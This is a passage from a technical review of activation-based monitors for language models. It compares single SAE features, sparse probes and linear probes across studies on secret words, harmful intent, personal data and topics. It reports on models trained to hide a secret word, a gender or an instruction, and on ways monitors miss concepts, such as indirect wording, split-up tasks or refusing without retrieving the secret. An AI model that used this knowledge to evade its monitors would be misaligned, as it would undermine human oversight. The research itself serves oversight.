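Finding the group is also slow. According to a forum post on *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. The paper proposes grouping features by how they respond to chosen concepts. When it swapped Dallas for Oakland and made similar changes to other prompts, 64% of features transferred to the new prompt, mostly in early layers. Features that favour saying a particular word were more specialised and sat in later layers. A monitor that relied on a "say Austin" feature would therefore be poor at detecting questions about Texas that have other answers.

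Some active features may also have little effect on the answer. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features for "green" fired on the same token of a prompt that the model answered with "Green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. A monitor could use either feature, since it needs only a reliable signal, not one that affects the answer. But counting active features can overstate how many the model relies on.

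Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases. The Texas experiment shows that a model can activate features for an unnamed concept, but not how often this happens.

### Models trained to hide a word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used SAEs in a second experiment and reported success rates. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version had its own secret word, such as "moon", "smile" or "clock", and learned to give hints without ever saying it.

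The training conversations didn't contain the secret word either. Another model wrote them and was told to hint at the word through means such as metaphors, riddles, and descriptions of how the thing it names is used and where it is found. The imaginary player never guessed correctly. Gemma therefore had to infer the word from the hints, many of which were paraphrases or contextual clues of the kind a single-feature monitor might miss.

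Cywiński and colleagues tried to read the secret word from the model's activations at layer 32 of 42 while the model wrote a hint. One method was the *logit lens*. A language model normally converts its last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. The researchers averaged each token's probability over the whole response, excluded tokens the model had written, and took the most probable of the rest as guesses.

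For the other method, the researchers used an SAE with about 16,000 features. They first matched features to the secret words by hand. For 19 of the 20 words, one feature was the clear match, while "dance" had two. They then found the features with the highest average activation over the response and checked whether a feature for the secret word was among them. In the "smile" model, the "smile" feature fired strongly on several tokens of a hint that never used the word.

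Each of the 20 models answered ten prompts, usually requests for a hint. The second column gives the share of all attempts that found the word, and the third gives the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts did:

| Method | Attempts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before the game | 2% | 15% |
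| The same, after three rounds of hints | 57.5% | 70% |
| Having another language model guess from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 12% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE, top five features | 35% | 55% |

A given feature would be among the top five of 16,000 by chance in about one in 3,200 responses. The secret word's feature was there in about one in three, so leaving a word unspoken doesn't have to silence the feature that someone would expect from its label, or activate other features in its place.

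The feature was outside the top five in the other 65% of responses, but a monitor that scans every token could have a recall above 35%, because averaging can hide a feature that fires strongly on a few tokens. The results don't include how often the "smile" feature fired in models with other secrets, so we can't estimate its false-positive rate.

Another model that only read the hints found the word more often than the SAE did. A monitor that reads the text may be the better choice when the text is clear enough for a reader to understand. Cywiński and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear in harder cases, such as a model that hides a goal and gives no hints about it.

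### When the model can refuse without using the secret

These success rates may also be too high. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) warned that training a model on a small set of conversations about one secret can bias its activations towards that secret, even when the secret is irrelevant. To prevent this, they added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data. An earlier draft had left out the ordinary chat, which made activation-based methods "unrealistically effective" for the guessing game. The first study doesn't describe any such precaution.

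The follow-up tested three kinds of secret. The first was a hidden word, as before. The second was the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but claimed not to know. The third was an instruction that the model had to follow without revealing, written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. A smaller model tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without information from the first model's activations.

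To stop general features from crowding out informative ones, the researchers changed how they ranked SAE features:

score = average activation × log(1 / density)

A feature's density is the share of tokens in a large body of text that activate it. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average activation of 4 and fires on half of all tokens, while a "moon" feature has an average activation of 1 and fires on one token in 10,000. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 2.8 and 9.2, so the "moon" feature ranks higher despite its lower activation.

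On ordinary prompts, such as requests for hints, information from the SAE or the logit lens improved the guesses in most settings. The same information from the model before it was trained on the secret did not help, apart from a small effect with Base64, which the model could already partly decode.

Direct questions about the secret gave a different result. Almost every method, including the SAE, failed to reveal the hidden word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the word is present in its activations in only a fraction of responses. Activations still helped reveal the other two secrets, but methods that didn't use them, such as making the model complete a sentence that would reveal the secret, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

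This matters for monitoring because the secret was in the model's weights throughout, but the monitor could identify it only when the model retrieved it. The researchers also suspect that secrets from more complex training may be spread more widely through a model's activations, which would make them harder to identify from one feature.

### Just before a missing noun

A third study helps to show where in the model an implied word becomes readable. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, mainly compare how people and models connect abstract words with experience. To find SAE features for this comparison, they left out nouns that the context made obvious:

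1. They chose 426 nouns related to the senses, inner states, social life or abstract ideas.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences for each noun, which had to end in that noun and make it as easy to guess as a simple riddle. One sentence for "surprise" describes people who seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark.
3. They deleted the noun and gave the rest of the sentence to Gemma 3 4B.
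4. They read the features on the last remaining token, where the model was about to produce the noun, and took each feature's median activation over the sentences for that noun.

With ten sentences, the median is above zero only if the feature fires on at least five. A feature that depends on the wording of one sentence therefore drops out, so the median is a rough test of whether a feature still fires when the wording changes.

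Few features passed this test in the first 15 or so layers. By layer 17, about halfway through the model, about 1,500 did, and from layer 24 onwards about 3,500 did. Chlapanis and colleagues think the earlier layers mainly process the words already in the text, while the later ones determine the next word.

With 3,500 features for 426 nouns, each noun has at least eight features on average. Some of these features must represent the surrounding scene, since ten sentences about surprises will often mention parties or friends. The study didn't include sentences that name the noun directly, so it can't show whether an implied noun activates more features than an explicit one.

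By contrast, the number of broader features (those active for at least five nouns of one category) rose only slightly after layer 15 and stayed about the same until the last layer. A monitor for a general theme such as emotion might therefore work at an earlier layer than a monitor for one specific word.

### The layer, the token and the next word

The hidden word was also easiest to read fairly late in Gemma 2 9B. In the "smile" model, the logit lens gave the word its highest probabilities around layers 30 to 37 of 42. A monitor placed too early might detect only the hints. The final layers can also be a poor choice, because they mostly prepare the next token. When Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, the versions shared the most features in the middle layers, while features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to each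 language.

The right token is harder to predict. In the guessing game, the secret word's probability often peaked on small words such as "a" and "the", perhaps because a noun usually follows them. In a more extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active on the line break between them, before the model wrote the second line. They were ordinary features for the word, but they represented the planned rhyme only on that token. Suppressing them made the second line end in "habit".

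A monitor that read only the last token of each line would have missed the plan, and one that averaged over tokens would have weakened its signal. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features to detect a plan.

In most of these examples, the model needed the concept for something it was about to write. It needed Texas to name the capital, the secret word to give a hint, and "rabbit" to complete the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It fires on sums, but also in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic journal citations, which don't mention addition but require the model to add two such numbers to predict a time or a year.

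Models can represent more than they need for the next word. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model gave the same answer to both ("Noor is the youngest"), but the phrase "contradiction between the statements" matched its activations on the contradictory puzzle, while "youngest person" matched them on the other. "Humour or irony" also ranked much higher as a match when someone used a phrase sarcastically than when they meant it.

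They used a method that is related to the logit lens and can read whole phrases. It does not use SAE features. In their main test, each of 2,400 prompts implied a concept that the model needed as an intermediate step. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light (the event horizon), the model had to identify the object as a black hole. Across five models, one version of the method ranked the unnamed concept among its top ten readings at one or more middle layers in 36.6% of prompts, and another version did so in 54.5%.

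Many of the failures happened because the right phrase was not on the method's list of candidates. After Gong and colleagues added the phrase, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and version. This test is closer to monitoring, where the concept to look for is chosen in advance. However, a place in the top ten at any of several layers is a much easier target than one feature crossing a threshold at a fixed layer, and all these prompts required the model to make the inference.

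### Can a monitor rely on the model's inference?

A single-feature monitor can catch an implied concept only if the model infers it and the chosen feature then fires. As an invented example, suppose the model infers the concept in 80% of texts and the feature fires in 70% of those. Recall is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A larger model might infer the concept more often, but the feature would still miss some cases because of narrow features, absorption and scores just below the cutoff.

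The first figure probably varies with the task. "The cook stands over the pot, waiting for the lid to rattle" doesn't require the model to infer anything about temperature. If the user then asks whether the pot is safe to touch, the model has to infer that the water is hot. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" may also have shared no strong features partly because the model didn't need to infer anything.

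This is some reason for optimism about monitoring a model while it answers. To reply usefully to a veiled request, a model usually has to understand what the user wants. But a user can split a task into steps that make sense separately, so the model never has to infer their purpose. A model may also refuse, or give a vague reply, without working out the details.

A monitor could try to make the model draw the inference by adding a neutral phrase to the text, such as "The temperature of the water is", and reading the features on the phrase's last token. The wording would matter, because "Is the water very hot?" could activate heat features by itself. None of these studies tested such a monitor. It would need extra computation, and if the model answers honestly, the monitor could use the answer instead. Reading the features would be most useful when the model might conceal what it has inferred.

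An inactive feature may therefore mean only that the task did not require the model to infer the concept. Experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that a model may not use information it has learned unless prompted to. When models rated how strongly words relate to qualities such as emotion and the senses, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average. When models listed free associations for a word, no model's correlation exceeded 0.37, and the models mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did.

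## Detecting harmful intent with one feature, several features or the whole activation

Users seldom say that they mean harm, so a monitor for harmful intent often depends on what the model infers. For example, someone who asks how to get into another person's email account may not use a word such as "harm" or "crime". In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of three harmful-intent detectors: a single SAE feature, a sparse probe on several features, and a linear probe on the whole activation. The linear probe generalized best to unfamiliar prompts, although they had expected the SAE features to do so.

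### The Google DeepMind experiment

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two public datasets. For data unlike the training set, they combined AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from these other sources.

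The researchers then made the task harder by disguising some of the harmful prompts, using different disguises in the training data and the new data. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks. In the training data, for example, a user might ask only how many words a harmful text contains, and in the new data, for synonyms of its key words. A detector that reacts to dangerous vocabulary would flag both of these harmless requests.

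They scored each detector by its AUROC, often shortened to AUC. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Perfect detection gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently once a threshold is set. Suppose 95% of harmful prompts score above every harmless prompt, and the rest score below all of them. The AUC is 0.95, and a monitor can catch 95% of harmful prompts without any false positives. The AUC is also 0.95 if every harmful prompt scores above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5%, but then a monitor can't catch any harmful prompts without also flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

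| Detector | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | Did not fit even the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| Several features | Nearly perfect from about five features, fitting the training set at about 20 | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |

The SAE had been trained on ordinary text rather than on the model's chat replies, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The best single feature then came close to the linear probe in some cases but did not match it.

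The SAE contributed to the linear probe's score, however, by revealing a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts in an early version included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse on new data.

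### Why several features can fit the data but generalise worse

A single feature can fail on the training set because it covers only part of the concept. Suppose one third of the harmful prompts are about weapons, one third about fraud and one third about hacking. Each topic has its own feature, which is active on every harmful prompt about that topic and on no other prompts. The weapons feature ranks a third of the harmful prompts above the harmless ones and ties on the rest, so its AUC is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.67. The sum of the three features has an AUC of 1.

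Now suppose half of the harmful prompts in the new data are about stalking, and the other half are divided equally among the old topics:

| Detector | AUC on familiar data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons feature | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Sum of three features | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe along a direction all four topics share | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three features fit the training data perfectly but cover only the topics in it. A linear probe can do better if the model has a direction for harmful intent that applies to all four topics.

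Harmless tasks can also cause false alarms. A weapons feature may fire when the user only wants a word count for a text about weapons. The sparse probe could learn to subtract a word-counting feature, but that wouldn't help with a new task such as finding synonyms.

These examples are invented. Smith and colleagues are unsure what caused the gap. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it in a few features. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns in the data as clearly as the real signal, so that nothing would lead a sparse probe to select the signal over those patterns. They think the cause is probably a mixture of these. The linear probe's success makes it less likely that "harmful intent" was too vague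 to detect.

Combining features by a fixed rule can also cause many false flags. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, chose 134 meaningful features from an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B and tested several rules on harmful and harmless prompts. Flagging a prompt when any of these features fired strongly gave 92.8% recall but a false-positive rate of 91.2%. Requiring eight features to fire on the same token lowered recall to 78.8% and the false-positive rate to 21.6%. Their SAE was trained on first-layer activations from only 1,500 prompts, so a better SAE might do much better.

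### The signal in the reconstruction error

Some of the loss occurs before anyone chooses features. An activation x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and an error r, so the reading of a linear probe with weights w also has two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · r

The features carry none of the second part. To measure its importance, Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on x and another on x̂. The second probe could draw on every active feature, so choosing too few features wasn't the problem. This is how much worse it performed:

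| SAE | Familiar test data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These are probably differences in AUC. If so, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 on new data, compared with 0.999 for the probe on x. It therefore ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on x.

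A loss this small on familiar data could become large on new data if the reconstruction keeps only some of the clues. Those clues may be enough for prompts like the ones in the training set but become unreliable when the prompts change.

Training an SAE doesn't prevent it from dropping useful information, because the reconstruction loss depends only on the size of the error. If the direction for a concept accounts for 0.5% of the variance, dropping it lowers the explained variance by only half a percentage point, for example from 80% to 79.5%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a more extreme example using artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs it tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

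*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which defends SAEs for other purposes, says they do worse at detection because they lose information. But if an SAE discarded only noise and misleading details, its features could generalise better than the raw activation. Smith and colleagues had hoped for something like this, but their results suggest that the discarded part included useful signal.

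### A feature chosen by its label or by examples

Harmful intent may be an unusually difficult concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary responses without it. Detectors that needed training received 144 labelled examples per concept. The test set had about 72 examples per concept, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, one of these might be a text about a bank that lends money.

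| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Concept direction from the difference between averages | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

Choosing a feature from examples instead of by its label closed about 90% of the gap to the linear probe. Most of the label-based monitor's weakness in this test therefore came from how the feature was chosen, not from using only one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels partly explain the result, since the labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. The ranking changed little when they added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which left the concept in only about 1% of texts.

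A single feature did much better here than in the harmful-intent experiment, probably because of how Wu and colleagues chose the concepts. They took each one from the label of an existing feature, so the dictionary was likely to contain a feature close to it. A concept chosen because it matters for safety may not have such a close match.

In AxBench, the classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the best feature. It may have relied on habits in GPT-4o-mini's writing, but its success also suggests that many of the texts used words typical of their concept. The results are therefore mostly evidence about concepts that are expressed directly.

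### Scarce data, rare positives, wrong labels and shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features help under difficult conditions. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising happy tweets, ungrammatical sentences or basketball players' names. For their main experiments, they took activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activations differed most between the two classes.

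They first simulated a practitioner choosing among five standard methods, including logistic regression, which is a linear probe. For each task, the practitioner chose the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test AUC if that option does well on the validation data by luck.

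| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | New language, altered names or harder examples, on eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

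In the tests with label noise and shifted data, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature whose description mentioned living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Removing features with irrelevant descriptions from the sparse probe raised the probe's AUC by only 0.024 on this task, so those features couldn't explain most of the drop.

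A feature chosen from examples may track an irrelevant difference between them. One feature separated human text from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Logistic regression on the whole activation had learned the same difference, so using the whole activation doesn't prevent this mistake.

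A single feature clearly beat the trained probes in one case. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the sentences had labels that differed from the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than either logistic regression or a probe on 128 features. This is because the probes were trained partly on the wrong labels, while the SAE learned its features without labels.

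The researchers also compared eight SAE designs released over about two years. Probes built on the newer designs performed slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

### When SAE features did better

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used Gemma 2 models to detect harmful prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and toxic text in five languages. Their SAE classifiers achieved a macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 and beat both a probe on the model's activations and a classifier based on word frequencies.

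Their linear classifier used all the SAE's features, up to 131,000 of them. For each feature, they added up its activation over all tokens and gave the classifier a 1 if the total exceeded 1, or a 0 otherwise. A feature that fires at 0.3 on each of four tokens would count as active, since its total is 1.2. This could help with dispersal, where many weak signals together indicate a concept.

The probe on the model's activations, by contrast, used only the last token. The SAE classifier may therefore have performed better because it used more of the text, not because SAE features are a better representation. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this objection and also found that converting features to ones and zeros didn't significantly help in their own tests.

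They also measured how much the choice of tokens matters. Taking each feature's highest activation over the whole text makes sense, because a feature often stands for something recognisable. Doing the same with each entry of the raw activation works poorly, because single entries have no such meaning. A fairer alternative is an *attention probe*, which learns both what to look for and which tokens to consult:

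score = Σ p_t (x_t · v), where p_t is proportional to exp(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation on token t, v is the direction the probe detects, and q determines how much weight each token gets. Training finds both v and q.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. On a subset of 60 tasks, SAE probes that took the highest activation over all tokens beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when both they and the standard methods could use either one token or all tokens, and the standard methods included attention probes.

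Gallifant and colleagues' result still shows that the full set of SAE features can support a good classifier, but not that these features beat an equally thorough probe of the raw activation. Their classifiers also transferred from English to other languages with only moderate losses in performance, whereas the "living room" feature failed completely in French. Using thousands of features may help because some work across languages even when the most obvious one does not.

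Single SAE features also distinguish between concepts better than single neurons do. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how differently a neuron or feature responds to different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average was 0.405 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 0.680 for the features of an SAE with about 65,000 features. Linear probes can still work well because they combine all the neurons instead of relying on one.

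### New data and new wording

These experiments are only partly relevant to indirect expression, because data can shift without the wording becoming less direct. Harmful requests in both familiar and unfamiliar datasets may name exactly what the user wants or only hint at it. Translating "living room" into French changes the words, but the French phrase still expresses the meaning directly.

A linear probe that reaches an AUC of 0.999 on new prompts could therefore still miss euphemisms or similes. The comparison between boiling water and 100 °C suggests this, since a probe trained on one form may have little sensitivity to the other. A direct test would train each detector only on texts that name a concept, then measure its recall separately on paraphrases, similes, contextual clues and references that require background knowledge.

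The results show that single features can be fragile when something other than the concept changes. Researchers have also found that SAE features can be less stable under small input changes than the activations they are computed from.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer work complicates the case for linear probes but doesn't reverse it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both linear probes and SAEs can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose a probe is trained to detect concept A. A raises its reading by 2, B leaves it unchanged, and C lowers it by 3 because the directions for A and C overlap. If every training text contains either A and B or B and C, the readings are 2 and −3, and a threshold of −0.5 separates them. A text with A and C gives −1, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses A.

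This could matter for similes, which often combine concepts that rarely occur in the same text. The paper proposes a method that still uses a dictionary but replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search, for each activation, for a small set of directions that reconstructs it. This takes more computation than multiplying by a fixed matrix, so it could be too slow for a monitor that has to run on every token.

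SAE features may also allow a smaller detector. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, found that topic detectors reading raw activations had to be several times larger to match those reading SAE features. They also cite a monitor for personal data at the Japanese company Rakuten, where SAE probes transferred to real traffic better than other probes. These results come from particular systems, but they weaken the claim that raw activations are always better.

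Another reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. Because this claim isn't about detection, it doesn't affect the detection results.

Linear probes need labelled examples, which may be scarce for the most worrying behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding many negative examples instead of keeping the classes balanced raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. These averages cover the five best probes in each case, so they don't show whether SAE features helped.

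Using GPT-4o-mini to double the number of spam examples raised recall by another 10.4 points on average. Creating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated texts, some of which were very similar to one another. Anyone training a probe to recognise indirect expressions should therefore check that the generated paraphrases differ from one another.

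### Known concepts and unknown expressions

Peng and colleagues argue that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers name a concept in advance and ask whether a text contains it, a task well suited to labelled examples. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as those that predict whether readers will click on a headline. A linear probe can predict the clicks, but it doesn't list the concepts that might explain them. They add that SAEs may yet become competitive for known concepts too.

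Their distinction reconciles many of the results, but it doesn't justify using a single feature to monitor for harmful intent. Whoever builds that monitor already knows which concept to detect, so a linear probe is the natural first choice if labelled examples are available. Smith and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion and gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but they kept using SAEs to investigate data and unexplained behaviour.

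When a concept is expressed indirectly, however, reviewers may know the concept but not the ways people express it. An SAE could help find them. Suppose reviewers discover 50 harmful requests that a linear probe missed. They could list the features that are more active on these requests than on ordinary ones, read the texts that activate those features, and look for a shared euphemism or scenario. They could then write more examples of it and retrain the probe.

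This is close to how Smith and colleagues found the question marks in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that one can also study a linear probe by reading the texts it scores highest. But a probe has only one direction, while an SAE can separate several patterns in the same set of texts. The method would still require reviewers to find some of the missed requests first, and it would reveal little about expressions that activate no recognisable feature.

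## Monitors that combine features: personal data at Rakuten and topics during generation

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses a monitor built on many SAE features to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. On real messages, the monitor outperformed probes on raw activations, whereas Google DeepMind found that such probes were better at detecting harmful intent. A monitor that combines features can catch expressions that any single feature would miss, but how well it works depends on how it combines them, both on each token and across the text.

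### Finding personal data in real messages

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the detector works. Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of Japanese and English messages before processing them further. Running costs had to be low enough to use the detector on every message, and avoiding misses mattered more than avoiding false flags. The detector also had to learn from synthetic messages, because Rakuten did not want to train on its users' personal data.

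The detector has three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reads each message alongside the larger model that answers the user.
2. An SAE with 32,768 features rewrites Llama's activation on each token at layer 12.
3. A classifier reads the features and labels the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of multiple decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether one feature is above 0.4 and, if not, whether another is above 0.7. The classifier can therefore recognise an address from one feature in Japanese and from a different one in English, which makes it well suited to cases where one feature substitutes for another.

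Goodfire compared it with other detectors trained on the same kind of synthetic data:

| Detector | Recall on real messages, compared with the random forest on SAE features |
|---|---|
| Decision trees on raw activations | Much lower |
| Attention probes, on raw activations or SAE features | Lower |
| A small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal for exact matches, higher for partial ones |

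An exact match requires the detector to mark exactly the right tokens, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them.

This result depended on the classifier as well as the SAE, since an attention probe that read SAE features also did worse than the random forest. Decision trees may also disadvantage raw activations, because each split tests a single entry, which seldom means anything by itself. Attention probes don't have this problem, and they lost less recall on real messages than the trees on raw activations did.

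On synthetic data, SAE features beat raw activations in Japanese and in mixed-language text, but not in English alone. Goodfire suggests its results differ from earlier work for several reasons, including the Japanese text and an unusually large difference between the training data and the real messages. Its dictionary was also small for the model's size, with eight features per activation dimension, while earlier studies mostly used 32. A smaller dictionary should have less feature splitting, so a classifier trained on few examples would have fewer narrow features to learn.

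The detector also found personal data much better than Llama did when prompted to do so, with an F1 score of 96% compared with 51%. Larger models could match the detector, but they cost between 10 and 500 times as much to run.

Goodfire built the detector, sells interpretability tools and advertises the Rakuten project to potential customers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But in its research account, Goodfire reports that the fine-tuned model did at least as well and says that some users should choose fine-tuning instead. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, also list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

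The results show that a classifier using many features can handle new formats and two languages. They provide less evidence about indirect expression, because most of this data has a recognisable form. A phone number is a string of digits, and an email address contains an @ sign. A message such as "I live above the bakery opposite the station" could reveal an address without stating it, but Goodfire didn't report results for such messages separately.

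### Labelling topics while a model writes

A company might want to know when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. Mallagundla and Patel built TopicScope for this purpose. It assigns one of seven business topics, such as law, finance or healthcare, to every token of a reply while the model is still writing.

TopicScope was trained on 7,000 of 10,000 synthetic conversations, and the rest were kept for validation and testing. Most of the conversations covered two to four topics. In a quarter of these multi-topic conversations, the reply moved to a new topic without a phrase such as "on a separate note". TopicScope learned from finished replies, but it also works on unfinished ones. A model's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the same text gives the same activations whether the model is reading it or writing it.

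Mallagundla and Patel used the last ten layers of Gemma 3, in versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters. From each layer's dictionary of 16,384 features they kept 150, which gave the detector 1,500 numbers per token. They tried three kinds of detector:

- A recurrent network (GRU) updates a running summary after each token.
- A convolutional network (ConvNeXt) reads a window of up to 379 recent tokens.
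- A transformer can consult every earlier token.

With the larger Gemma, the recurrent network had a macro-F1 of 87.4% when the researchers kept the features with the most total activation, and 96.4% when they used labelled examples to choose the features that differed most between topics. The most active features presumably included many that fire on any business text and so can't distinguish topics.

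The detectors also worked on replies that Gemma generated. They assigned 90% to 98% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about when their features were chosen from labels or chosen separately for each token. However, these replies had no token labels, so a detector that confused two requested topics would still have scored well.

Mallagundla and Patel also altered their synthetic test replies by inserting jokes and small talk, removing a topic, reordering the topics, or replacing a passage with another on the same topic. No change lowered macro-F1 by more than 5 percentage points. The largest drop came when the transformer was tested on reordered topics, probably because every training reply had followed the order of the user's questions. The convolutional network never lost more than 1.1 points.

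These figures come from detectors that have 15 to 43 million parameters and select 150 features per layer separately for each token. The smaller detectors, which always use the same features, lost at most 3.6 points when the researchers inserted small talk.

They did not test indirect wording. Their closest test replaced a passage with another ordinary text about the same topic, which left the scores unchanged. A passage about a duplicate charge will usually mention payments or refunds, however it is worded. Evidence of a topic also builds up over hundreds of tokens, while a veiled threat might take only one sentence.

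Mallagundla and Patel also trained the same detectors on raw activations. These are the results for the larger Gemma, with the SAE features chosen by how much they differ between topics:

| Detector | Macro-F1, raw activations | Parameters | Macro-F1, SAE features | Parameters | Parameters including the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.3% | 20.7 million | 96.4% | 2.1 million | 5.9 million |
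| Convolutional | 97.5% | 9.7 million | 95.5% | 3.6 million | 7.4 million |
| Transformer | 94.9% | 7.6 million | 95.0% | 1.4 million | 5.2 million |

The detectors on raw activations are about three to ten times as large, and only the convolutional one is clearly more accurate. The last column adds the 3.84 million parameters needed to compute the chosen SAE features, which narrows the size difference.

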